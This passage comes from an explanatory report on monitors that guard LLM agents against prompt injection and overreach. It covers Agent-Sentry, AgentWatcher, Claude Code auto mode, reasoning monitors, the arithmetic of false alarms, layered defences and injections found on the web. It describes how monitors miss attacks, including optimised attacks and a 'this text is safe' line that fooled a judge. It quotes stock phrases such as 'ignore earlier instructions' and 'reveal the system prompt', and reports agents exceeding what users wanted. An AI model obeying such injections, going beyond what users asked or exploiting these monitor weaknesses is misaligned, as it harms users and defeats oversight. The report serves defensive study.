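Another kind of monitor learns what an agent usually does and looks for departures from it. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) describes one that checks each action in up to three stages.

The monitor records where every argument of a tool call came from: the user's request, a trusted source such as the contact list, or an untrusted one such as an email. A small classifier, trained on recorded harmless and hijacked runs, then estimates the probability that the call is malicious. It uses 17 features, including the order of the tools and the share of arguments from untrusted sources. The monitor allows the call if the probability is below 0.33 and blocks it if the probability is 0.66 or higher. The classifier doesn't interpret the text of the emails, so rewording the attack should make little difference.

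The monitor checks calls that score in between against a list of recipients, account numbers and similar values from earlier harmless runs. If that check is inconclusive, an LLM judge compares the call with the user's request. In the email assistant's case, the stranger's address comes from an outside email, and earlier requests for a summary presumably never led the assistant to send a file.

Sequeira and Iqbal tested such a monitor on 3,299 harmless runs and 2,081 runs in which an injection had succeeded. The monitor blocked 96.8% of the attacks and allowed 96.4% of the harmless runs, and it needed the judge for only 3.1% of its decisions. It did worse on shopping and GitHub tasks, where harmless actions often use values from untrusted pages. The attacks in training and testing came from the same two benchmarks, so an unfamiliar kind of attack could well get past the monitor more often.

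*AgentSentry* (2026), which describes a different system with nearly the same name, notes that legitimate tasks also contain unusual branches and optional tool calls, so a departure from the norm may be harmless. The origin of a value also doesn't establish whether the user authorised its use. For example, a user who asks an agent to pay the bill in a file wants it to take the account number from that file. Sequeira and Iqbal concede that their judge can't reliably catch a fake invoice that looks just like a real one. They also leave out attacks that change only what the agent writes, such as a false summary, because those involve no tool call to check.

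### An LLM judge that reads the actions

An LLM judge can work without a rule for each attack or a history of normal runs. Meta's AlignmentCheck, the slower half of LlamaFirewall, compares the agent's actions with the user's request, so it can catch an attack even when the wording is unfamiliar. In Meta's test on AgentDojo, though, agents finished slightly fewer tasks with AlignmentCheck than without it.

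Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge that checks any action Claude Code's allow rules don't let through. The rules let through actions with little potential for harm, such as reading files or editing them inside the project. The judge first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it decides to block, it looks at the same material again and reasons before it answers.

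A monitor built on a language model can be misled by text in the trace. Anthropic therefore gives its monitor only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, without the agent's prose or the tools' results. When Anthropic included the prose and results, the monitor did worse on a set of real dangerous actions. When it gave the monitor only the tool calls, the monitor missed fewer of these actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. But under the chosen design, if an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the monitor can't tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it.

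The quick decision flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, and the second look cut this to 0.4%. Together, the two steps missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, does not authorise overwriting the project's history. A judge might make the same mistake when a user tells an email assistant to "deal with my mail".

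These real cases involved no attacker. Overreach can be harder to catch than an injection, since the action still serves the user's goal.

### AgentWatcher looks for the text behind an action

*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, April 2026) takes almost the opposite approach. Its judge reads untrusted text, but only the passages that seem to have caused the action.

To find those passages, AgentWatcher runs the user's task, the retrieved text and the proposed action through an open model with eight billion parameters. It measures how much attention the action's tokens pay to each token of the retrieved text, averaged over all the model's layers and attention heads. If a(i) is that average for token i, a window of ten tokens starting there gets the score

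S(i) = (a(i) + a(i+1) + … + a(i+9)) / 10.

AgentWatcher keeps the three best non-overlapping windows, plus the 150 tokens before and 50 tokens after each, for about 630 tokens in total. A second, smaller model then reads this text along with the user's task, the action and written rules about what counts as an injection. It outputs a short reason, a verdict and, if it finds one, the injected instruction.

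| Benchmark | Attacks that succeed, no defence | With AgentWatcher | Tasks completed, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 22% | 1% | 73% and 71% |
| InjecAgent (tool use) | 24% | 4% | Not measured |
| WASP (web browsing) | 31% | 2% | 99% and 99% |

On AgentDojo, the judge did just as well when Wang and colleagues gave it all the retrieved text instead of selected passages, so the selection does not explain why those attacks failed. Selecting passages helped more with long material. In a test on source code, it reduced the success rate of one kind of attack from 10% to 3%.

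Each check took 8.2 seconds on a data-centre GPU, and Wang and colleagues recommend reserving it for risky actions. They also tested attacks that a program had optimised against both the agent's model and the judge. These attacks succeeded 6% to 8% of the time, compared with 55% to 60% without AgentWatcher. This result is encouraging, but the test used a code-completion task rather than an agent with tools.

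On a harder benchmark, AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 48.3% of the tasks. In one task, the agent had to buy a pencil set and came across an email from Alice that asked for a light bulb and included her login details. The judge flagged the email as an injection, although the benchmark classifies it as harmless. A person who knew nothing more about Alice might have flagged it too.

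AgentWatcher also instructs the judge to flag an injection that the agent has ignored. If the agent's model resists nearly every attack, most of the judge's correct alarms would therefore interrupt tasks that were going well.

### Auditing only the actions that look risky

Running a judge on every action is expensive. In October 2026, Zhang, Yang and Xu tested whether rules could select which actions to judge. When an action triggers a rule, Claude Sonnet 5.5 audits it using the task description and the most recent trace records, then labels it benign, suspicious or malicious. One malicious verdict or three suspicious ones flag the run.

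A language model also wrote the rules. This optimiser started with a single rule, to audit anything that changes data or sends it out, and a general audit prompt. In each round it studied harmful runs that the monitor had missed and harmless ones it had flagged, then proposed new rules and a new prompt. Zhang, Yang and Xu kept a revision only if it raised

J = TPR − FPR − 0.1 × C/C₀,

where TPR is the detection rate, FPR the false-positive rate, C the number of tokens spent on audits per run and C₀ the number at the start. A revision that doubled nothing but the cost would therefore have to add more than it took away. Five rounds on 80 runs raised J from 0.325 to 0.829.

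The runs came from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of 356 workplace tasks in which an agent uses a shell, files, a browser and a chat with simulated colleagues. Some of these colleagues press the agent to do something unsafe. Zhang, Yang and Xu replayed published runs by Claude 3.7, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. They kept only the runs where a rule-based checker and a GPT-4.1 judge agreed on whether the run was safe. The final test had 149 runs, 81 of them harmful, on tasks that the optimiser had never used.

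| What the monitor audits | Harmful runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 66 of 81 (81.5%) | 8 of 68 (11.8%) | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Actions chosen by the first gate | 30 of 81 (37.0%) | 9 of 68 (13.2%) | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Actions chosen by the tuned gate | 59 of 81 (72.8%) | 4 of 68 (5.9%) | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned gate used 69% fewer tokens than the full audit and raised half as many false alarms, but it detected seven fewer harmful runs. The first gate sent the auditor nearly three times as many actions as the tuned gate but caught half as many harmful runs. Much of the improvement between the two gates therefore probably came from better instructions to the auditor.

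The full audit caught ten harmful runs that the tuned gate missed. In five of them, the gate had skipped the decisive action. The skipped actions were a software package upgrade, a Python call missing from the gate's keyword list, a final report that no rule covered, and two browser clicks that the trace recorded only by number. In the other five, the gate had the auditor examine the right actions, but the auditor judged them too mildly. The tuned gate caught three runs that the full audit missed, and both missed twelve others.

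Anthropic's safety filter sometimes refused to process an audit request, mostly when the trace contained harmful material. Zhang, Yang and Xu counted each refusal as a flag, so some of the detections are refusals rather than judgements. One refusal depended on the word "silently" in a task about taking screenshots. Of the tuned gate's 59 detections, 14 rest on a refusal alone, and without them its detection rate could be as low as 55.6%. Treating a refusal as an alarm is sensible in practice, but a company that uses another provider's model might not get the same refusals.

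The false-positive rate was also less stable than it appears in the table. On a separate set of 74 runs, tuning doubled it from 12.1% to 24.2%, because the monitor kept judging several harmless runs suspicious.

Harm in OpenAgentSafety comes from malicious users and careless agents as well as from prompt injection, so the 72.8% is not a detection rate for prompt injection alone, and the study doesn't give one. The four models are old, and newer ones would fail less often and perhaps less obviously. Removing the runs on which the two graders disagreed probably made the test easier as well.

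Zhang, Yang and Xu also simulated two groups of cooperating agents, one attacked from outside and one containing a compromised member. The monitor caught all 20 attacks, flagged none of 20 harmless runs, and used over 80% fewer tokens than a full audit. The harmless runs contained no legitimate but sensitive operations, though, so little in them would have triggered the gate.

### Attacks that the model had already obeyed

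A monitor behind a well-trained model matters only for attacks the model fails to resist. Those attacks may be unusually good, so a detection rate over all attacks can be misleading. The table shows how often attacks succeeded with and without each monitor. Auto-review is OpenAI's equivalent of Anthropic's auto mode.

| Monitor | Agent's model | Success without the monitor | Success with it | Share stopped |
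|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignmentCheck | Ten older models | 17.6% | 2.9% | 84% |
| AlignmentCheck, after Prompt Guard | Ten older models | 7.5% | 1.75% | 77% |
| Agent-Sentry | Models such as GPT-4o-mini | 100% (successful attacks only) | 5.7% | 94% |
| AgentWatcher | GPT-4o-mini | 22% | 1% | 95% |
| AgentWatcher | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 1% | 98% |
| Auto-review | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% | 69% |
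| Auto mode | Claude Fable 5.1, in a browser | 2.64% | 0% | All of about 29 |

AlignmentCheck stopped about three quarters of the attacks that had got past both the models and Prompt Guard. It stopped a slightly larger share when used alone, so the attacks that Prompt Guard misses seem to be a little harder for AlignmentCheck to catch too. However, all of these attacks used the same template.

Agent-Sentry allowed 95.1% of harmless runs on the original tasks of AgentDojo and AgentDyn. None of the models in its test resisted injection well.

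The Auto-review figures are more informative because GPT-5.6 Sol is recent and OpenAI had trained it against injections. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that reviews any action that would leave the coding agent's sandbox. In OpenAI's own test, the reviewer rejected 99.3% of synthetic injections aimed at running outside code, stealing secrets or uploading data. It rejected 90.2% when deletions and tampering were included, though many of the extra misses were actions it rated too minor to block.

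Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the outside test behind the table's figures, in which Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. Auto-review stopped only 69% of the attacks that GPT-5.6 Sol would have carried out. Anthropic commissioned the test and sells a competing product, and OpenAI has since released a newer version. Still, a lower rate than the 99% on a developer's synthetic attacks would be expected if the attacks that beat the model are the harder ones. The reviewer also receives only the actions that try to leave the sandbox, which could explain part of the gap.

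The same test gives little information about Anthropic's monitor. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any Claude model in auto mode, but only 0.09% had succeeded without it. If that average covers 720 attempts on each of three models, only two attacks succeeded without auto mode. The browser test on Fable 5.1 had more attacks for auto mode to stop, but auto mode also scans tool results for injections, so we can't tell how many of those attacks the judge stopped.

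Apollo Research, a British safety organisation, tested the judge more directly by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding traces. The judge missed 12% of the attacks, but only 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Anthropic had never received some of the attacks in that test set, which covered several kinds of harmful behaviour, not just injection.

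People who approve actions one at a time catch far fewer dangerous commands than the judge does. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to use a coding agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the judge blocked 89% of the same commands. After 50 or more earlier requests, the testers refused about 5% of the dangerous commands.

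### When does an agent decide to follow an injection?

How much warning a live monitor can get depends on when the agent commits to the attack. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how early the outcome is settled. They replayed AgentDojo runs up to the moment when the agent first received the injected text, then let the agent continue from there four or eight times. If all the continuations ended the same way, reading the text had settled the outcome. If some obeyed the attacker and others didn't, something later had decided it.

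Let p(s) be the probability that the agent obeys after starting point s, and p̄ the average over all starting points. The share of the variation in outcomes that is fixed at reading time is

V = Var[p(s)] / (p̄(1 − p̄)).

V is 1 if each starting point always leads to the same outcome, and 0 if every starting point carries the same risk.

For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, V was 0.91 when the model acted without writing out its reasoning. With reasoning on, V fell to 0.62, so more than a third of the variation arose after the agent had read the attack. Reasoning also lowered the share of runs in which Qwen3-8B obeyed the attack from 42% to 32%, but raised it from 62% to 80% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 6% to 51% for a small NVIDIA model.

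Jia and colleagues then cut the reasoning off partway and let the model continue. On the banking tasks, 66% of the variation was settled when Qwen3-8B read the injection, 78% after 30% of the reasoning, and 87% after 70%. So a monitor has some time to intervene, and the agent's reasoning contains evidence of where the run is heading.

### Monitors that read the reasoning

Jia and colleagues tested whether language models could use that evidence. Each monitor received the reasoning so far and the injected instruction, which no live monitor would know in advance. The researchers used AUC, where 0.5 is guessing, to measure how well predictions separated runs that obeyed the instruction from runs that resisted it after the same starting point. After 30% of the reasoning on the banking tasks, having the agent continue the run repeatedly predicted the outcome with an AUC of 0.78. GPT-4o and a DeepSeek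 model without reasoning scored close to 0.5. They could tell that a situation was risky but not what a given run would do. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and the same DeepSeek model with reasoning came within 0.03 to 0.17 of the best possible score across the tests.

Sometimes the reasoning contains no sign of the attack. In one run, the injection asked the agent to change the user's password. Halfway through its reasoning, the agent was looking for last month's bill and had not mentioned a password. It then changed the password, as did all four continuations from that point. Every monitor that read the reasoning rated the risk near zero.

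A lookahead monitor did catch that case. It runs the agent four times from the unfinished reasoning and has a judge read the resulting tool calls. With GPT-5 as the judge, the monitor came within 0.04 of the best possible score without being shown the injection. But each check requires four extra runs of the agent, and simulating more than one step requires a safe copy of the mail server and every other service involved.

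Judging the real call was more accurate still, with an AUC of 0.97 to 1.00 for GPT-5 and Claude. Jia and colleagues object that judging the call leaves no time to intervene, which is a problem for a monitor that can only send an alert. At an enforcement point, the harness can hold the call until the verdict arrives, so no early warning is needed. The email assistant could hold each message to an outside address for a second or two, or eight seconds with AgentWatcher, and the worker would barely notice. Reading the reasoning early is more useful when an agent must act faster than that.

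More general research on reasoning also gives mixed results. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studied open models that had received misleading hints. In 55.4% of the cases where the reasoning acknowledged a hint's influence, the final answer did not. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint had influenced the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it. The hints were not injections in tool results, so these percentages may not apply to such attacks.

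Companies can't always get the full reasoning, either. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) notes that the API for Claude 4.5 models returns only a summary of the reasoning, so a customer's monitor could read nothing more. Anthropic regards checking actions and monitoring reasoning as complementary. A check on actions can catch a harmful call even if the reasoning hides its purpose, while a reasoning monitor can catch a bad intention behind a call that looks harmless.

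In the timing study, two runs of the same attack on a reasoning agent ended the same way only 65% to 94% of the time, depending on the model and the tasks. Most benchmarks run each attack once, so all these detection rates are somewhat uncertain, and small differences between monitors may be due to chance.

### Finding the source afterwards

A monitor that reads finished traces can also look for where an attack entered. *AgentTracer* (2026) reconstructs the chain from injected text to the resulting action by comparing what the agent did with what the user wanted. On 300 logs from each of two benchmarks, it detected 97.3% of injections on average and found the entry point with 94.2% accuracy.

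DriftNet does a similar job with a network of under two million parameters, far smaller than any LLM judge. It found exactly where the attack entered in 98.7% of hijacked traces and flagged none of the 218 in which the agent had resisted the attack. Pinjari and Saint-Germain warn that one program generated all the traces, and that a classifier could label 86% of them correctly using only the fictional people and organisations they mention. They also cite a test on other traces in which leading general models reached an F1 score of only 76.7% at judging whether a run was safe. DriftNet's near-perfect scores are therefore unlikely to hold on a company's real logs.

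*AgentTracer* attributes some of its errors to agents that deviate from the user's request without an attacker's influence. If the email assistant sent a file to the wrong person by mistake, the trace would contain an action that didn't follow from the request, and an investigator could spend a long time looking for an injection that hadn't happened.

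## How many false alarms would monitoring raise in a live system?

A detector that does well in tests can raise more than a thousand false alarms for each attack it catches in a live system, because nearly everything the system handles is harmless. A second check removes most of these false alarms but also discards some true alarms. An agent can also finish an action before anyone reads the alert.

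### A million tool outputs a day

Suppose a company's agents receive a million tool outputs a day, ten of which contain an injection. The company uses a detector that catches 82% of injections and flags 1% of harmless outputs, as the best of Liu's fifteen detectors did on AgentDojo. An LLM judge then checks each flagged output. The judge has the same detection rate (81.5%) and false-positive rate (11.8%) that Zhang, Yang and Xu measured when they audited every action.

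| | Injections | Harmless outputs | Share that are injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tool outputs | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the detector | 8.2 | 10,000 | 0.08% |
| Flagged by the judge as well | 6.7 | 1,180 | 0.56% |

The company still gets about 176 false alarms for each real one. The two pairs of rates come from different tests. One test used single tool outputs, and the other used whole runs, many of which contained no injection. Combining the rates therefore only illustrates the arithmetic.

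If π is the share of items that are attacks, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate, then

precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

The first term counts the attacks flagged, and the second term in the denominator counts the harmless items flagged. Dividing one by the other gives

real alarms / false alarms = π/(1 − π) × D/F.

In the example, there is one injection for about every 100,000 harmless outputs. The ratio of detection rate to false-alarm rate (D/F) is 82 for the detector and about 7 for the judge. Together they raise the ratio of injections to harmless outputs nearly 570 times, so one alarm in 176 is real. For half the alarms to be real, D/F would have to reach 100,000, which means that a detector that caught 82% of injections could flag only about eight of every million harmless outputs.

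When attacks are rare, even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Axelsson described this problem for computer intrusion detection in 2000, and Google encountered it when scanning the web for injections. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) calculated that a trained injection detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are real attacks, would be 89% when one text in ten is an attack, 43% at one in a hundred and 7% at one in a thousand.

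One way to reduce false alarms is to check only high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of the cases, as *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests. If only 20,000 of the day's tool calls sent something outside the company, and all ten injections aimed at such a call, checking only those calls at the detector's rates would raise about eight real alarms and 200 false ones. It would miss any attack that did its damage inside the company, such as by deleting files.

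### Tests in which attacks are common

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviewed eleven evaluations of trace monitors, including those of Agent-Sentry, DriftNet and LlamaFirewall. In test sets that mixed attacks or anomalies with harmless items, the attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the set, and no evaluation varied that share. If attackers hijacked one run in a thousand, fewer than 3% of Agent-Sentry's blocks would be correct at its reported detection and false-alarm rates.

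Abbasi and colleagues then ran AlignmentCheck's published prompt on recorded AgentDojo runs and calculated its precision for an attack rate of 2%, far higher than in the example above. With an open Llama model as the judge, AlignmentCheck usually ranked hijacked runs above harmless ones (AUC 0.93), but its precision was only 9.6%. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, precision rose to 32% on AgentDojo but was 5.4% on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic traces.

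The false alarm rate also depends on the kind of harmless work being monitored. On AgentDrift, a simple classifier flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs and 38.7% of harmless runs designed to be hard to classify. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard. The harmless outputs that reach the judge in the example are also hard to classify, because a detector has already flagged them, so the judge would probably flag more than 11.8% of them.

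Claude Code's auto mode had a much higher false alarm rate in a stress test than in real use. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, a rate that would still produce 4,000 false alarms per million calls. In the outside stress test, which BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises, it blocked 19.8% of acceptable actions and missed 81% of unacceptable ones. The test's 128 scenarios varied how precisely the user had described the job and how much damage an error could do. A company's daily traffic should contain fewer borderline cases than the test did.

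### Zero false alarms in a small test

At its default threshold, Liu's best detector flagged none of AgentDojo's 339 clean outputs. If its true false-positive rate is p and the outputs are independent, the chance of seeing no false alarm in n outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean result is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is approximately p = 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 339 outputs it gives an upper limit of about 0.9%, or nearly 9,000 false alarms a day in the example. The same detector flagged 0.7% of the 1,533 harmless outputs from τ-bench. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, a company would need about 300,000 harmless outputs without a false alarm.

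DriftNet raised no false alarms on 218 traces, but that result is also compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 1.4%. These upper limits are somewhat too low, because outputs from the same task tend to resemble each other and so are not fully independent.

A monitor's low false-alarm rate on one kind of traffic may not predict how well it works on another. A text classifier that Abbasi and colleagues trained on AgentDrift flagged none of the 825 harmless test runs there and caught 76% of the attacks. On AgentDojo, it flagged nothing and so missed every attack.

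### How much does another layer add?

If a company uses two checks and either can block an action, an attack succeeds only when both miss it, but their false alarms add up. Two independent checks that each flag 1% of harmless items would together flag about 2%. If both must agree to block an action, as in the example above, false alarms fall but misses add up. Auto mode's two-step judge works this way. According to gu-log (2026), its second step raised the share of real overreach it missed from 6.6% to 17%.

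When either check can block, the benefit depends on whether the two miss the same attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the probability that two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂ both miss an attack:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. If ρ is 0, the combined miss rate is the product of the two layers' miss rates. If ρ is 1 and the miss rates are equal, the second layer catches nothing that the first one misses.

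Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different checks missed the same actions, using 560 agent actions that should have been blocked. One LLM judge missed 59 of them, or 10.5%. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4%, but only seven actions (1.3%) got past both the judge and the rules. That is close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent (0.105 × 0.134). A second judge also missed 10.5%, and 29 actions (5.2%) got past both judges, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. The correlation between the two judges' misses was about 0.43.

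The rules were much more useful as a second layer, even though they were the less accurate check. Choosing a judge from another company made little difference. Better rules did not always help either. A package of cloud-security rules cut the rule layer's own misses by a fifth but did not improve the combined result, because the judges had already caught every action that mattered to it.

Yang tested actions from fixed test sets, but an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. The rules missed 53% of cloud-related actions, which the standard rules did not cover. Yang also could not tell whether judges share a particular blind spot or fail on the same hard cases. Stronger judges may not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that more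 capable models make more similar errors.

The misses of LlamaFirewall's filter and judge overlapped much less than those of Yang's two judges. Of the attacks that the agents had obeyed, 10% got past both the filter and the judge, compared with the 7% expected if their misses were independent, but the test used only one attack template.

Defences used together can also raise more false alarms than separate tests suggest. Alotaibi and Ahmed stacked seven defences against jailbreaks. They predicted from each defence's individual results that the stack would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%.

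### Do filters miss the attacks that models obey?

A filter is most useful if it catches the attacks that would succeed against the model. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, sent 210 injections through three filters and then to two small open models with no other protection. On the larger model, the injections that ProtectAI v2 had missed succeeded 38% of the time, and those it had caught succeeded 46% of the time. For the larger version of Prompt Guard 2, the rates were 44% for missed injections and 37% for caught ones. These differences are within the margin of error, so whether a filter misses an attack seems unrelated to whether the attack works on the model. Those two filters let through between 53% and 68% of the attacks that worked.

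Biswas found that the three detectors and an LLM judge all missed most injections that changed the form of the model's answer, for instance by translating it or replacing words with emoji. The detectors missed between 69% and 97% of these, and the judge missed 80%. When Biswas added a sentence telling the judge that the text was safe, the judge missed 31 attacks it had previously caught, but ProtectAI v2 and Prompt Guard 2 each caught more than 100 additional attacks because the sentence looked like an injection.

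Some detectors use the model's internal activity rather than the text. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) tested how well five such methods recognise attacks that succeed and attacks that fail. On a Qwen model, PIShield separated failed attacks from harmless text with an AUC of 0.90, but successful ones with only 0.64, so it overlaps with the model's own resistance. Attention Tracker, which measures whether the model's attention shifts away from the user's task, scored 0.95 on successful attacks and 0.69 on failed ones. That makes it the better complement to a model trained to resist attacks. The two methods differed in the same direction on a Gemma model. Both require access to the model's internals, so a company that rents its model cannot use them.

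### Acting before the alert is read

In the email assistant's log, the confidential file left the company eleven seconds after the mail server returned the attacker's message. A security team can use an alarm about such a message in three ways.

| Response | Effect on the theft | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking check | The harness holds the message until the check returns a verdict, usually within seconds | The task stops, or the worker has to approve the message |
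| Delayed execution | The harness queues the message for, say, fifteen minutes so that a person can cancel it | The message arrives late, and a reviewer spends time on it |
| Later investigation | The file has gone, but the team can revoke access and look for similar messages | An analyst spends time on it |

Delayed execution suits email better than tasks in which the agent needs the result before it can continue. It also requires enough people to review the alarms. If each alarm took five minutes, the 1,187 alarms in the example would take 99 hours a day to review. That would occupy more than twelve people working eight-hour shifts, and they would find seven attacks. Without the judge, the work would require more than 100 people.

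Running the judge only on flagged outputs greatly reduces its token use. The full audit by Zhang, Yang and Xu used about 5,900 tokens per action. At that rate, judging the detector's 10,000 daily alarms would take about 59 million tokens, compared with 5.9 billion for judging every output.

Reviewers may also become careless, as Anthropic's testers did after dozens of permission requests. An analyst who has closed 176 false alarms might well close the next one without reading it properly. Anthropic reports that auto mode's block rate, by contrast, did not change with session length.

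AINews reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviewed tens of millions of runs in about five months, classifying each within 30 minutes of its completion and alerting human investigators to suspicious ones. That is at least 130,000 runs a day, so a 1% false-positive rate would have produced at least 1,300 false alarms daily. The monitor looks for misbehaviour by the agents themselves, not only for injections. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI says faster reviews could eventually allow checks before an agent acts.

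A review after 30 minutes would come far too late to stop the email theft but could interrupt a longer attack. SANS describes an incident in which an attacking agent issued about 20,000 commands and took four days to go from first reconnaissance to a full attack. It also estimates that AI attackers gain privileges and move between computers about 47 times faster than human benchmarks.

The guidance from SANS and AWS therefore calls for circuit breakers that automatically suspend an agent when it crosses a threshold. Help Net Security reports that the guidance also proposes measuring "attack surface minutes", the time a weakness stays exploitable before controls contain it. AWS's *Agentic security* recommends containing some behaviour immediately and leaving other cases to human judgement. If a breaker instead tripped on every alarm in the example, it would suspend agents about 1,180 times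 a day without cause.

### Thirty days of normal behaviour

SANS and AWS advise companies to record at least 30 days of an agent's normal behaviour before tuning alerts, starting with the riskiest agents. Help Net Security points out that those agents are already running while companies collect this data. Microsoft uses periods of 7 to 180 days in its own behaviour analytics, depending on what it measures.

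After a month, the company in the example would have 30 million tool outputs, enough to measure even a very low false-positive rate. It would not have to label them all, because when attacks are this rare, nearly every alarm is false, and the share of outputs flagged is almost the same as the false-positive rate. The detection rate is harder to measure, because nobody knows how many attacks went unnoticed. The company would have to plant test injections and count how many the monitor catches.

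The recording can also include an attack already under way, and a monitor trained on it could learn to treat that attack as normal. The recording becomes outdated when the agent gets new tools. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools their simple classifier had learned, its false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66%.

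## What have live systems and real incidents shown?

Scans of the public web have found thousands of planted instructions, most of them crude and very few aimed at stealing anything. There is much less public evidence about attacks on companies' own agents. In the best-documented recent cases, AI agents broke into companies without using prompt injection. Several victims took about five days to notice, and some learned of the intrusion only when an AI developer told them.

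### Planted instructions on the public web

Anyone can put text on a website and wait for an AI system to read it, and researchers can search the same pages. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026) reports a search of Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots each hold two to three billion pages.

Google first searched pages for well-known injection phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. It then used its Gemini model to assess the purpose of each suspicious text and whether it fit the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results. The later stages were necessary because most raw matches were harmless. Many came from research papers and security articles that quoted injections to explain them.

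Some of the real injections were pranks, such as instructions for AI assistants to change their tone. Others were meant to make assistants recommend a business or to keep AI agents away. One sent agents to a page that never finished loading, apparently to waste their resources. A few were meant to steal data or delete the files on the user's computer, but Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work. Google also found little sign that attackers were using the data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025.

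Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gives no absolute numbers, so the rise is hard to interpret. It could easily be chance if the count went from 50 to 66, but not if it went from 5,000 to 6,600.

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion pages from Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 phrases and got 27,860 matches. After checking the matches, largely by hand, they accepted 12,075 as injections, on 9,676 pages. They added 3,312 from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, for a total of 15,387. They queried those two services directly for the phrases, so only the Common Crawl figures indicate how common injections are.

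On those figures, about one page in 124,000 contains an injection. That is close to the rate in the earlier example of a million tool outputs a day, but most of the injections on these pages would do a company little harm. The table covers all 15,387 injections, some of which have more than one purpose.

| Purpose | Injections | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | Return a list of random numbers |
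| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | Do not train on this content |
| Expose AI bots | 3,096 | Include a certain word if you are an AI |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Ignore earlier instructions and do something else |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | Treat this page as the authoritative source |
| Steal data | 13 | Reveal the system prompt |

Website owners had planted 78% of the injections, often to interfere with programs that copy their pages. Visitors' comments accounted for only 1.4%. Just 54 templates covered 95% of cases. Only 48 injections promoted a job candidate, the same problem the recruiter had with CVs.

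About 87% of the injections were hidden from a person viewing the page, in places such as HTML comments, text in the background colour, or the headers a server sends before the page. A harness that passed the model only the visible text would remove most of them, at least until attackers adapted.

Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether models would follow the injections. They took 100, each from a different page, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four forms, from plain text to the server's raw response. The models followed the injection in 81 of the 5,200 runs, or 1.6%.

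Small models that received plain text followed injections most often, at a rate of 8%. Converting a page to plain text removes the formatting that would show a model which parts were hidden. The commercial models followed 0.6% of the injections across all four forms. Models also rarely followed injections in the raw responses, but a quarter of those runs ended in an error, mostly because the page was too long for the model.

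Summarising a page is much simpler than running an agent with tools, so these rates don't measure the share of web agents that attackers could take over. The injections also weren't written to beat a particular product, unlike the attacks in the Gray Swan competitions.

Both studies count attempts on public pages. They don't show how many injections reached a company's agents, how many the agents followed, or how many a filter or monitor caught. They also leave out email, private documents and most social media. They can miss injections on public pages too, because a website can show its injection only to AI agents and give the archive's crawler an ordinary page. Searching for known phrases would miss the message sent to the email assistant, because it reads like a routine project note.

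### What security companies have recorded

Security companies can observe traffic that a web archive doesn't contain. In February, Microsoft (2026) described what it calls AI recommendation poisoning. A "Summarize with AI" button on a website opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary, but it also instructs the assistant to remember the company behind the site as a trusted source or to recommend it first.

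This attack falls between direct and indirect injection. The company writes the text, but it arrives as the user's own message. A model trained to rank user messages above tool outputs would therefore give this text the higher rank.

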